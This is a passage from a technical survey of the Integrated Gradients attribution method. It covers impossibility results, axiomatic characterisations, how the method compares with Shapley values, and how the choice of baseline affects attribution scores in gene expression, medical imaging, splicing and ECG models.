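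Other methods that satisfy the axioms have the same problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and sensitivity (b) determine the scores when a function depends on only one feature. That feature gets the whole difference in output, and the others get zero. Linearity extends the result to sums of such functions, so adding the same terms for thousands of other genes to $F$ and $G$ does not make the two models any easier to tell apart.

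The argument requires models flexible enough to be nonlinear between the baseline and the input, and a question about behaviour near the input, at some distance from the baseline. If the analyst knew that the model was linear, a positive score for a gene whose activity is above its baseline would answer that question. For nonlinear models, the score still establishes that the model depends on the gene somewhere along the line from the baseline to the input, which is true of both $F$ and $G$.

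The plain gradient does distinguish them, since at the input it is 1 for $F$ and −2 for $G$. These values correctly predict the effect of any change small enough to stay on the same straight piece of the function. But the gradient violates completeness and sensitivity (a). A score cannot always both describe local behaviour and satisfy completeness. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, small changes at $x = 2$ have no effect on the output, so a score that described local behaviour would be zero, but completeness requires 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau likewise report that simple attempts to write a local version of the sensitivity axiom lead to contradictions.

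These theorems concern the worst case. They show that the scores cannot rule out a model like $G$, but not that training tends to produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, in which IG and SHAP often did little better than guessing on such tasks. They advise defining the task first, after which simply running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the one-gene example, a single run at $x = 1.8$ is enough. For 16,335 genes, changing each one in turn takes 16,335 runs per tumour. This is feasible for a small network, but testing combinations of genes quickly becomes impractical.

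### Responses to the theorems

One response is to give up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorems as a main reason for designing an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. The proof therefore does not apply to the method, but this does not show that its scores are more informative.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, decide what the scores for these functions should be, and build other functions from them. With one natural choice of scores, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly. These scores don't satisfy completeness, but the gene's score would still be the same in $F$ and $G$, because the two models have the same output at the input.

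They also show when the choice of method matters little. For a smooth function, every method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity gives the scores

$$\frac{\partial F(x_0)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i') + \text{remainder},$$

where $x_0$ is any fixed point. For inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and methods whose scores change little when the function changes little, the remainder is at most $L d M / 2$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature of the function, and $L$ measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the function. If the model is nearly linear, all these methods therefore give nearly the same scores as the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The guarantee is weak for gene expression, because $d$ is in the thousands. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the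 more closely the smoothed function follows the network, the larger its curvature becomes.

Because the methods are similar, their agreement is poor evidence that they are accurate. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, IG and gradient times input with the effects of directly changing a model's internal features. How closely the methods agreed with each other did not track how closely they matched those effects.

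Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader negative result. They start from the set of functions the model could be, given what the analyst knows and the prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. If the analyst knows only that the function is differentiable, even the exact gradient at the input is uninformative, because the function can bend immediately beyond that point. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

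In the same framework, gradients become informative if the analyst knows that the function has small gradients and little curvature, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. In the one-gene example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 1. If the slope of a smooth model cannot change by more than 0.9 per unit of $x$, it must still be at least 0.1 at the input. Lowering the gene's value slightly would then lower the risk, which a positive score alone could not establish. Biologists who publish IG scores could use the gradients they have already computed along the line to estimate how quickly the slope changes.

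Additive scores can fail even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents theorems in which they fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that this is more troubling than their unsurprising failure on highly complex functions. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that IG does not address interactions between features. For example, $ab$ and $(a + b)/2$ both rise from 0 to 1 between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and IG gives each gene 0.5 in both models. But setting gene $a$ back to zero eliminates the whole output in the first model and only half of it in the second.

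## Whether the axioms single out one method

IG satisfies all six axioms, but other methods might too. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by claiming that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Both claims are false as stated, but later work has corrected them by adding axioms.

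### Sharing a telephone bill

The argument comes from the economics of cost sharing. Suppose the departments of a university share a telephone system, and $F(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ is the total cost when department $i$ makes $x_i$ minutes of calls. The university wants to divide the cost so that the shares add up to the total.

One solution comes from a theory of games that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. It treats every department's demand as growing from zero to its actual level, with the demands always in the same proportions. At each moment, a department's marginal cost is the rate at which the total cost rises with its demand. Its price per minute is the average of these marginal costs along the way. Multiplying that price by the department's minutes gives its share of the total, which equals its IG score with a baseline of zero. Samet and Tauman report in *The Determination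 of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982) that Cornell University adopted these prices for its internal telephone billing.

Demand could also grow along other paths, for example one department at a time. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved that the cost-sharing methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are the averages of path methods whose paths are monotone. Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem instead of giving their own proof, reasoning that cost sharing is mathematically the same problem as attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

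### Paths that turn back

Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the two problems differ. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost is zero when nobody makes a call, never falls when someone makes more calls, and has a continuous gradient, and that no share is negative. A network's output, however, can fall as a gene becomes more active, and its gradient can jump. Some attributions must be negative whenever the output is lower at the input than at the baseline, because completeness requires them to add up to the change in output.

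Friedman's ban on negative shares excludes paths that turn back, but nothing in the 2017 axioms does. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $F(a, b) = ab$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. Their path raises $b$ to 1, raises $a$ to 1, then lowers $b$ back to 0. The output rises by 1 as $a$ rises and falls by 1 as $b$ returns to 0, so $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores −1. On any monotone path $b$ stays at 0, so both features score 0. The method satisfies all four axioms in the claim, but its scores cannot be an average of scores from monotone paths.

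Adding sensitivity (a) would exclude this path, but not another one that Lundstrom and colleagues constructed. That path starts at $(0, 0)$, goes once around the edge of the unit square, and then runs straight to $(1, 1)$. For other inputs, the square becomes a rectangle with the baseline and the input at opposite corners, so a feature with the same value in both never changes along the path. For $F(a, b) = ab^2$, this path gives $a$ a score of −2/3 and $b$ a score of 5/3, while IG gives 1/3 and 2/3. The negative score for $a$ is strange because raising $a$ never lowers the output.

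Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature may get a negative score. For functions with a continuous gradient, averages of monotone path methods are the only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b).

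If a function decreases anywhere, the proof adds a steep linear function, such as $100a + 100b$, so that the sum never decreases and Friedman's theorem applies to it. Linearity then lets us subtract the scores of the linear part, which are the same on every path. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and max units, provided that almost every path in the average meets the kinks on only a negligible part of its length.

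They leave open whether the original four axioms, without the new one, imply that a method is an average over paths, if the paths may turn back. Any such theorem would have to limit the length of the paths. For $F(a, b) = ab$, each lap around the square adds 1 to one score and subtracts 1 from the other, so an average over paths with ever more laps may not converge.

### What symmetry leaves open

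Even among monotone paths, symmetry preservation doesn't require a path to be straight. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that it only requires the path to keep two features equal throughout when they have equal baseline values and equal input values. If their values differ at either end, the path can curve. They construct such paths by adding a bend whose size depends on how much the features differ and is zero when they are equal.

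Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give another example, for inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

The method preserves symmetry because two features that move the same distance have the same exponent and so move in step. When the distances differ, the features move out of step. For example, for $F(a, b) = ab$, baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0.5)$, the path is $(t,\ 0.5\,t^{0.25})$. Feature $b$ rises mostly early, and the scores are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, whereas IG gives each of them 0.25. Measured gene activities are hardly ever exactly equal, so symmetry preservation alone would leave the path for a real tumour almost unconstrained.

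A stronger symmetry axiom, which requires scores to swap whenever two interchangeable features swap their values, still allows other paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead add affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when an analyst changes a feature's units and adjusts the model and the baseline to match. For example, a temperature must get the same score in Fahrenheit as in Celsius.

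The analyst can choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. These features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry preservation makes them move in step, along a straight line. The line stays straight when converted back to the original units. Among methods that use a single monotone path, IG is therefore the only one that satisfies both axioms. This holds for networks built from ReLU units, max units and analytic functions (smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, that match their Taylor series around every point), wherever IG is defined.

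### Characterisations that do not assume a path

Considering only single-path methods is an assumption, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify on the grounds that these methods need little computation. Their other characterisations start from all methods that score features relative to a baseline.

One of them uses proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$ has an output of 1 at the input $(1, 3)$, and IG divides it into 0.25 and 0.75. For the same class of networks, IG is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for investors who put money into a common fund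 than for the inputs of a model.

This result closely resembles one from 1982, when Samet and Tauman proved that five axioms single out Aumann–Shapley prices for cost functions with a continuous gradient, including functions that decrease. Their list included a positivity axiom, which the 2017 argument lacked. They also considered a stricter version of that axiom, under which prices may not be negative even if the cost is non-decreasing only near the actual demand. If the shares need not add up to the total cost, the only prices that satisfy this version are the marginal costs at the actual demand, up to a constant factor. In a network, these correspond to the plain gradient.

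Another characterisation uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares slopes. If the output rises no faster with gene $a$ than with gene $b$ at every combination of values between baseline and input, then the score of $a$ divided by its change from baseline must not exceed the same ratio for $b$. The axiom also applies when the two genes belong to different models, and it requires a score of zero for any feature that has not changed from baseline. For analytic functions, IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). Some slopes do not exist in ReLU networks, so one must either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the axiom in terms of small finite changes.

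The last characterisation starts from products of powers. For $F(a, b) = a^{100} b$, with a baseline of zero, IG gives $a$ a share of 100/101 because $a$ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take this division in proportion to the exponents as an axiom. They also require the scores of a function to be the limit of the scores of its Taylor polynomials around the baseline. Only IG satisfies both requirements for analytic functions. ReLU is not analytic, but the analytic function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$ approaches it as $\alpha$ grows. If this function replaces every ReLU in a network, the new network's IG scores converge to those of the original, provided that the straight line from the baseline to the input meets the original network's kinks at most at a negligible set of points.

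### When the line runs along a kink

That proviso fails for the earlier example of $\max(a, b)$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. IG is undefined there, so the characterisations do not apply.

The smooth approximation gives a sensible answer here, even though the convergence theorem does not cover this case. If we write the maximum as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and smooth the ReLU, the slope for each feature is 1/2 wherever $a = b$, so each feature gets a score of 1/2.

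Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, reached the same answer by extending Aumann–Shapley prices to functions with kinks. His rule averages the slopes just beside the line, taken in randomly chosen directions. The slope of the maximum with respect to $a$ is 1 on one side of the line $a = b$ and 0 on the other, and a random direction is equally likely to lead to either side, so the average is 1/2. Haimanko proved that this rule is the only one that satisfies the standard cost-sharing axioms for non-decreasing piecewise linear functions and for a class of convex functions.

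### IG and Shapley values

Without the restriction to a single path, Shapley values also satisfy all six axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. This holds for the version in which features keep their baseline values until they are switched to their input values. It averages over $n!$ paths, each of which switches the features one at a time in a different order.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on $\min(a, b)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $a$ is always the smaller feature, so the output equals $a$ and IG gives scores of 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change. In each order, the first change has no effect because the other feature is still zero, so the second feature gets the whole increase. Each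 feature therefore scores 1/2 on average.

Suppose this function is a model's estimate of how much of a protein complex a cell can assemble, where each complex needs one molecule of $a$ and one of $b$. Molecule $a$ is in short supply, so a little more of it would raise the output, while a little more or less of $b$ would change nothing. The IG scores reflect the effects of these small changes. The Shapley values are equal, which reflects the fact that removing either molecule would reduce the output to zero. A biologist who used IG to predict the effect of knocking out $b$ in the model would be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

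IG and Shapley values also respond differently to changes in $b$ in the same function. If $b$ is 0.99 instead of 3, it becomes the scarce molecule, and IG gives scores of 0 and 0.99. Raising $b$ to 1.01 changes them to 1 and 0, so $b$ loses its entire score even though more of $b$ never lowers the output. This violates demand monotonicity, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines as the requirement that raising a feature must not lower its score if the output never falls as that feature rises. Shapley values satisfy this axiom, and here they move from 0.495 each to 0.5 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such instability in IG requires a gradient that changes abruptly, since a limit on how fast a model's gradient can change also limits how fast its IG scores can change with the input.

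Shapley values, however, violate proportionality. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$ at $(1, 3)$, neither feature alone raises the output, so each gets 0.5, even though $b$ contributes three times as much to the sum.

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity and sensitivity (b). Adding scale invariance and demand monotonicity leads to methods that average over orders, such as Shapley values. Adding scale invariance and a form of proportionality leads to Aumann–Shapley prices, and hence to IG. No method can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality. The six axioms do not determine which of these two properties matters more, so someone who wants a unique method must decide.

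How much the decision matters depends on the model. For the earlier two-gene example, $\sigma(2a + b - 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 1)$, IG gives 0.667 and 0.167, while the Shapley values are 0.723 and 0.111. In any binary logistic regression, the two methods rank the genes in the same order, from most positive score to most negative. They can rank genes differently in networks where genes interact, as they do for $a^2 b$ at $(1, 1.5)$ if another gene's score lies between the two methods' scores for $a$ or for $b$.

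IG also takes less computation than a Shapley value, which requires many orderings of the genes, each taking about as many runs of the network as there are genes. Sundararajan and colleagues add that switching features one at a time creates mixtures of input and baseline that may be very unlike the training data, and they suspect this could distort the scores.

### The case for the straight line

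*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that the various characterisations strengthen the case for IG, but that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is a fair description of the 2017 argument, but it is too strong for the characterisations based on proportionality or symmetric monotonicity, which do not assume a path. In those, the extra axiom determines the path, so the case for IG is as strong as the case for that axiom.

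Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They suggest using the less common axioms to identify when IG is preferable, and expect that other properties would favour other methods in other situations.

Sundararajan and colleagues had given another reason for the straight line besides symmetry: it is mathematically the simplest path. Lerma and Lucas accept this reason, describing their own curved paths as artificial and saying that using one instead of the straight line would need a justification.

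## The baseline: what a score is measured against

IG satisfies the axioms whatever baseline its straight-line path starts from, so the analyst has to choose the baseline on other grounds. The choice can determine which genes rank highest.

### How the baseline enters the scores

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two genes, even when the model, the tumour and the prediction stay the same. For example, a model might be $F(a, b) = 2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activities of two genes, and a tumour might have activities of 3 and 4. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, gene $a$ scores $2 \times 3 = 6$ and gene $b$ scores $1 \times 4 = 4$. With a baseline of $(2.5, 1)$, gene $a$ scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and gene $b$ scores $1 \times 3 = 3$.

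The baseline sets the total to be divided among the genes, $F(x) - F(x')$, which is 10 for the zero baseline and 4 for the other. It also sets each gene's distance from its baseline value, and a gene's score is that distance times its average gradient. Gene $a$ drops to second place because its activity of 3 is close to its baseline value of 2.5.

If genes interact, changing one gene's baseline can also change another gene's score. For $F(a, b) = ab$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each gene a score of 0.5. With the baseline $(0, 0.5)$, the total is still 1 and gene $a$ still moves from 0 to 1, but its score rises to 0.75. This is because the gradient for $a$ equals $b$, which averages 0.75 along the line instead of 0.5.

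A feature at its baseline value scores zero, which is a problem when that value is a sign of disease. Suppose a network recognises melanoma partly by its dark colour, and the analyst uses a black image as the baseline. If a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.05, a skin pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and both have the same average gradient, the skin pixel scores 16 times as much as the lesion pixel. With a white baseline, the lesion pixel is 0.95 from the baseline and the skin pixel 0.2, so the lesion pixel scores almost five times as much.

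*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with pressure recordings from the oesophagus. Healthy swallowing produces waves of high pressure. Some disorders show up as missing waves, so the diseased parts of the recording have values close to zero. A zero baseline therefore suppresses the scores where a doctor would look.

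### What makes a good baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. If it is, the scores add up to roughly the output itself, and one can interpret them without mentioning the baseline.

They add that a score of zero is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If this image were the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, the attributions could contain traces of the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input alone. Later work calls this missingness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) studies image classifiers and discusses the assumptions about missing features behind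 each choice of baseline.

More than one input can represent an absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues note that neither a black image nor one of random noise contains objects, but they prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. The zero vector corresponds to no actual word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

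The two criteria can conflict. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed an all-black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them, and it still returned boxes and class scores. They conclude that a baseline usually cannot have both a neutral input and neutral outputs. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is nearly impossible in a deep network, so they keep the black image and use the network's output for it as the reference. The attribution scores then explain only how the output for a photograph differs from that reference.

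For some classifiers, the criterion of a near-zero output is ambiguous, because such an output can mean either that the model gives the disease almost no probability or that it favors neither class, depending on which output the analyst explains. If a network divides a probability of 1 between "diseased" and "healthy", any baseline with almost no probability of disease is a confident prediction of "healthy". That baseline fails the criterion when the analyst wants to explain a prediction of "healthy". The problem is smaller with 33 types of cancer, since an even division gives each type a probability of only 0.03. In a two-class model with a single logit, a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5 for each class.

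### Zero, mean, noise and blur

A baseline of zeros is simple and always gives the same result, but its meaning depends on what the numbers measure. In gene expression data, it represents a tumour sample with no RNA from any gene, which would not contain living cells. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* that some genomic features, such as the length of a stretch of RNA, cannot be zero.

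Using the dataset mean as the baseline keeps every feature within its usual range. The scores then measure what makes a sample unusual, but they depend on which samples the dataset contains. Suppose a gene has an activity of 10 in breast tumours and 2 in all others. If a tenth of the samples are breast tumours, the mean is 2.8, and a breast tumour lies 7.2 above it. If half are, the mean is 6, and a breast tumour lies 4 above it. Adding patients to the dataset can therefore change a tumour's score for this gene, even if the model stays the same.

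A mean can also describe a sample that could not exist. If a mutation is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and half the patients have it, the mean is 0.5, a value no patient can have.

A random noise baseline removes structure without favouring dark or bright values, but the scores depend on the draw. In a linear model whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, a pixel with weight $w$, value $x$ and baseline value $x'$ scores $w(x - x')$. If $x'$ is drawn uniformly from that range, the score has a mean of $w(x - 0.5)$ and a standard deviation of about $0.29|w|$. A mid-grey pixel is therefore as likely to get a positive score as a negative one. Averaging over many draws removes this randomness, but in a linear model it gives the same scores as a uniform mid-grey baseline.

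A blurred baseline keeps the input's large shapes and removes its detail, so the scores measure the effect of sharpening the picture. A pixel in the middle of a large, even patch hardly changes when blurred and so scores close to zero, even if the network relies on the patch. Blurring also requires neighbouring features to be related, as they are in images. The columns of a gene expression table can be in any order, so averaging each gene with the next one would be meaningless.

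### A baseline at which the model is undecided

A maximum-entropy baseline is an input for which the classifier gives every class the same probability. Entropy measures uncertainty, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The scores then explain how the features moved the model from complete uncertainty to its prediction.

Usually a great many inputs have this property. The earlier two-gene model, $\sigma(2a + b - 3)$, is undecided wherever $2a + b = 3$. For the input $(2, 1)$, its output is 0.881, so any undecided baseline leaves 0.381 to divide. The scores depend heavily on which one the analyst picks:

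| Undecided baseline | Score of gene $a$ | Score of gene $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| (1, 1) | 0.381 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0.762 | −0.381 |

Gene $b$ can be as important as gene $a$, irrelevant, or evidence against the disease, depending on which undecided point is the baseline. One could choose the undecided point closest to the input. Here that point is $(1.2, 0.6)$, which gives scores of 0.305 for gene $a$ and 0.076 for gene $b$. But changing the units in which one gene is measured could change which point is closest. In a deep network, the closest undecided input may also be an adversarial example, like the altered microscope, that differs from the original input only in tiny ways that mean nothing to a human.

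### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of looking for one good baseline, an analyst can use many. Geiger and colleagues describe expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that draws baselines from the training data, computes IG from each and averages the results. With $K$ baselines $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(K)}$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\, x^{(k)}\big).$$

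The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. A dark pixel no longer automatically scores zero, because most of the training images have a different value at that position.

In a linear model, expected gradients give the same scores as a single baseline at the mean of those samples, but in other models the scores can differ. Suppose a model's output is $F(a) = a^2$, which is high for both abnormally high and abnormally low gene activity, and that half the patients have $a = -1$ and the other half $a = 1$. Every patient then has an output of 1, so for a patient with $a = 1$, the IG score is zero with a baseline from either group, and the expected gradients are zero too. The mean baseline of 0 gives the gene a score of 1, but only because it compares the patient with an activity level that no patient has.

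Averaging over baselines also has problems. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports, using photographs as examples, that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably because a randomly chosen photograph differs from the input almost everywhere, so the gradient at nearly every background pixel is multiplied by a nonzero difference. Geiger and colleagues add that medical images of different people do not match anatomically. The image halfway along the line between two such images is a mixture of two bodies.

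### Average samples and healthy controls

After the usual rescaling of gene expression data, a baseline of zeros represents the average sample. If the baseline is instead the mean of healthy controls, the scores reflect how the patient differs from people without the disease.

The gene KLK3 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It codes for prostate-specific antigen, which healthy and cancerous prostate tissue both produce in large amounts and most other tissues hardly produce at all. Suppose a network trained to distinguish 33 cancers uses KLK3 to recognise prostate tumours. Compared with the average tumour in the dataset, a prostate tumour has very high KLK3 activity, so the gene gets a high score. Compared with healthy prostate tissue, the tumour may have almost the same KLK3 activity, in which case the score will be close to zero. Both scores are correct about the network,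 but the high score reflects how it identifies the organ and would mislead a researcher looking for changes caused by cancer.

Healthy controls, however, can differ from patients in more than the disease. If the controls are younger, or another laboratory processed their samples, some gene measurements will differ for those reasons. IG attributes part of the network's output to these genes whenever the output depends on them.

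A researcher can also compare two diseases by using one as the baseline for the other. *GANMEX* criticises the usual practice of filling the baseline with a single value, chosen as an afterthought. It uses a generative network to produce baselines for "one-vs-one" attributions, which explain why a classifier chose one class rather than another specific class. For a lung tumour, the baseline could be a different type of lung cancer, so that genes expressed similarly in all lung tissue would contribute little.

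### Enhanced Integrated Gradients

Jha and colleagues tested several biological baselines on a network that predicts RNA splicing. In splicing, a cell cuts some segments out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. Cells in one tissue keep certain segments, called exons, that cells in another tissue skip. The network predicts how often each of six mouse tissues includes an exon, using 1,357 features of the surrounding sequence. Many of these features are variants of one another, so the team combined them into 781 groups.

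They wanted to know which groups matter for exons that the hippocampus includes more or less often than other tissues do. For each group, they tested whether its attributions ranked higher in these exons than in a random set of exons, correcting for the number of tests. As a check, they compared two random sets with each other, and no group was significant.

With a straight path, the number of significant groups depended almost entirely on the baseline:

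- **Zeros:** 0 groups.
- **Encoded zero:** 73 groups. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the data from it. Jha and colleagues set this list to zeros and used the reconstruction as the baseline, which they interpret as the average of the training data.
- **Median:** 621 groups. These baselines are real exons that every tissue always includes. Jha and colleagues chose those closest to the median of all such exons, measured in the original features and not in the autoencoder's compressed version.

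Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a larger number is not necessarily better, and they offer two further tests. In one, the median baseline ranked known brain-related features higher than Deep SHAP (a method that combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values) did, while the encoded-zero baseline performed about as well as Deep SHAP. But this test favours the median baseline, because they had selected the known features by comparing brain-specific exons with always-included ones, the same comparison that the median baseline makes.

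In their other test, they trained new networks on the significant groups alone. Accuracy stopped improving after 70 to 100 groups, and all versions that found more groups than this predicted about equally well. The extra groups found with the median baseline may be real, but they added little to the predictions. The failure of the zero baseline matters more, since earlier models of splicing had identified hundreds of these features as relevant. Curved paths from the same baseline did find significant groups, so the baseline alone did not cause the failure.

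Comparing an image with another class can reveal features whose absence matters. Jha and colleagues explained handwritten 5s relative to a typical 3. The highlighted pixels included a stroke at the upper left that should be present, and strokes at the upper right and lower left that should be absent. With a blank baseline of all zeros, a missing stroke gets no attribution because its pixels already equal their baseline values.

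The method also suggested a new hypothesis, that the protein A1CF regulates splicing in the liver. Jha and colleagues used the encoded-zero and median baselines on exons that the liver splices differently, and found a significant sequence pattern that matched A1CF's binding site. They then found that the exons whose splicing changed in mice without the A1cf gene overlapped significantly with the liver-specific ones. Separate measurements showed the protein binding near many of them. These experiments, unlike the attributions, are evidence for the hypothesis.

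### A healthy version of the same patient

The average image of healthy people still differs from a patient's image in ways unrelated to the disease. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose a counterfactual baseline, an artificial image of how the same patient might look without the disease. To meet their criteria for semantic missingness, it should be a plausible medical image in which the classifier detects almost no evidence of the disease, and it should resemble the patient's own image as closely as possible.

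In the ideal case, the baseline differs from the patient's image only in the pixels responsible for the change in the prediction. All other pixels are then at their baseline values and score zero, and the responsible pixels share the whole change in output. A generated image will not be perfect, so Geiger and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. For a smooth model, if a baseline $b$ lies at a distance $\delta$ from the ideal baseline $x^*$, then

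$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^*) \rVert \le C\,\delta ,$$

where $C$ depends on how steep the model is, how quickly its slope changes and how far the patient is from the ideal baseline. A closer baseline has a lower maximum error, although its actual error can still be larger than that of a more distant one.

They generated the healthy images in two ways. A variational autoencoder compressed each image into a short code, which they adjusted until the classifier leaned towards "healthy". A diffusion model instead added noise to the image and removed it again while steering the result towards healthy examples, without consulting the classifier. They applied both to recordings of oesophageal pressure, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and brain scans with tumours. For each image they had a mask marking the diseased area, and they measured how much of the total attribution fell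 outside it:

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones (white) | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Mean of healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

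The generated images did best overall, but the ranking of the simpler baselines changed between datasets. A black image was the best of these for brain scans and among the worst for chest X-rays. The mean of healthy images did poorly on brain scans, perhaps because averaging many differently shaped brains produces a blur. Gene expression data do not have this alignment problem, since each column measures the same gene in everyone.

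Even with the best baseline, 60% of the attribution fell outside the marked area in the brain scans, and 85% in the chest X-rays. Some of this outside attribution may be correct, because a classifier can use areas that a doctor did not mark. A lower percentage shows that the scores agree better with the doctors' markings, but does not necessarily mean that they describe the network more accurately.

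Geiger and colleagues also inserted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was the ideal baseline. As they moved the baseline from the original scan towards the generated images and then to black, agreement between the attributions and the inserted object gradually declined.

The gradients in IG did remove many irrelevant changes between the two images. IG gives a score only where the images differ, so the generator alone could have determined the explanation. Geiger and colleagues tested this by using the difference between the images as the explanation, without any gradients, and between 87% and 97% of that difference lay outside the marked areas.

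The method still gives a score of zero to any feature that the generator leaves unchanged, even if the classifier depends on it. For example, if the classifier relies on a bright watermark from a particular clinic, a healthy-looking baseline with the same watermark would hide this dependence, but a black baseline could expose it. Someone looking for signs of disease may prefer the counterfactual baseline, but someone checking the classifier for errors should also try others.

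Applying the idea to tumours requires a healthy version of each patient's gene expression, but for most patients TCGA has no RNA measurements of their own normal tissue. Geiger and colleagues mention that Duell and colleagues had already combined IG with counterfactual baselines for tabular medical records, but had not compared them with other baselines.

### Aligning heartbeats

A plausible baseline can still produce misleading scores if its features do not line up with those of the input. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) studied a network that recognises physical activities from the heart's electrical signal. They reject a zero baseline because a living heart never produces a signal that stays at zero. Instead, they use a recording made while the person was sitting, because cardiologists compare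 a recording with a normal one.

The two recordings may begin at different points in the heartbeat. Suppose one beat has the values $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ and the baseline contains the same beat one step earlier, $(0, 5, 0, 0)$. The differences between them are 0, −5, 5 and 0, so IG can assign large scores to two of the values even though the heartbeats are identical. Shifting the baseline one step later makes all the differences zero.

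Getnet and colleagues try every shift within one heartbeat. For each, they multiply the two signals point by point and add up the products, then choose the shift with the largest sum. They applied this to recordings from 54 people doing seven activities, including walking, running and climbing stairs. The highest scores fell around the P and T waves, two low bumps before and after the main spike of each beat. The spike scored low, they say, because exercise affects it least.

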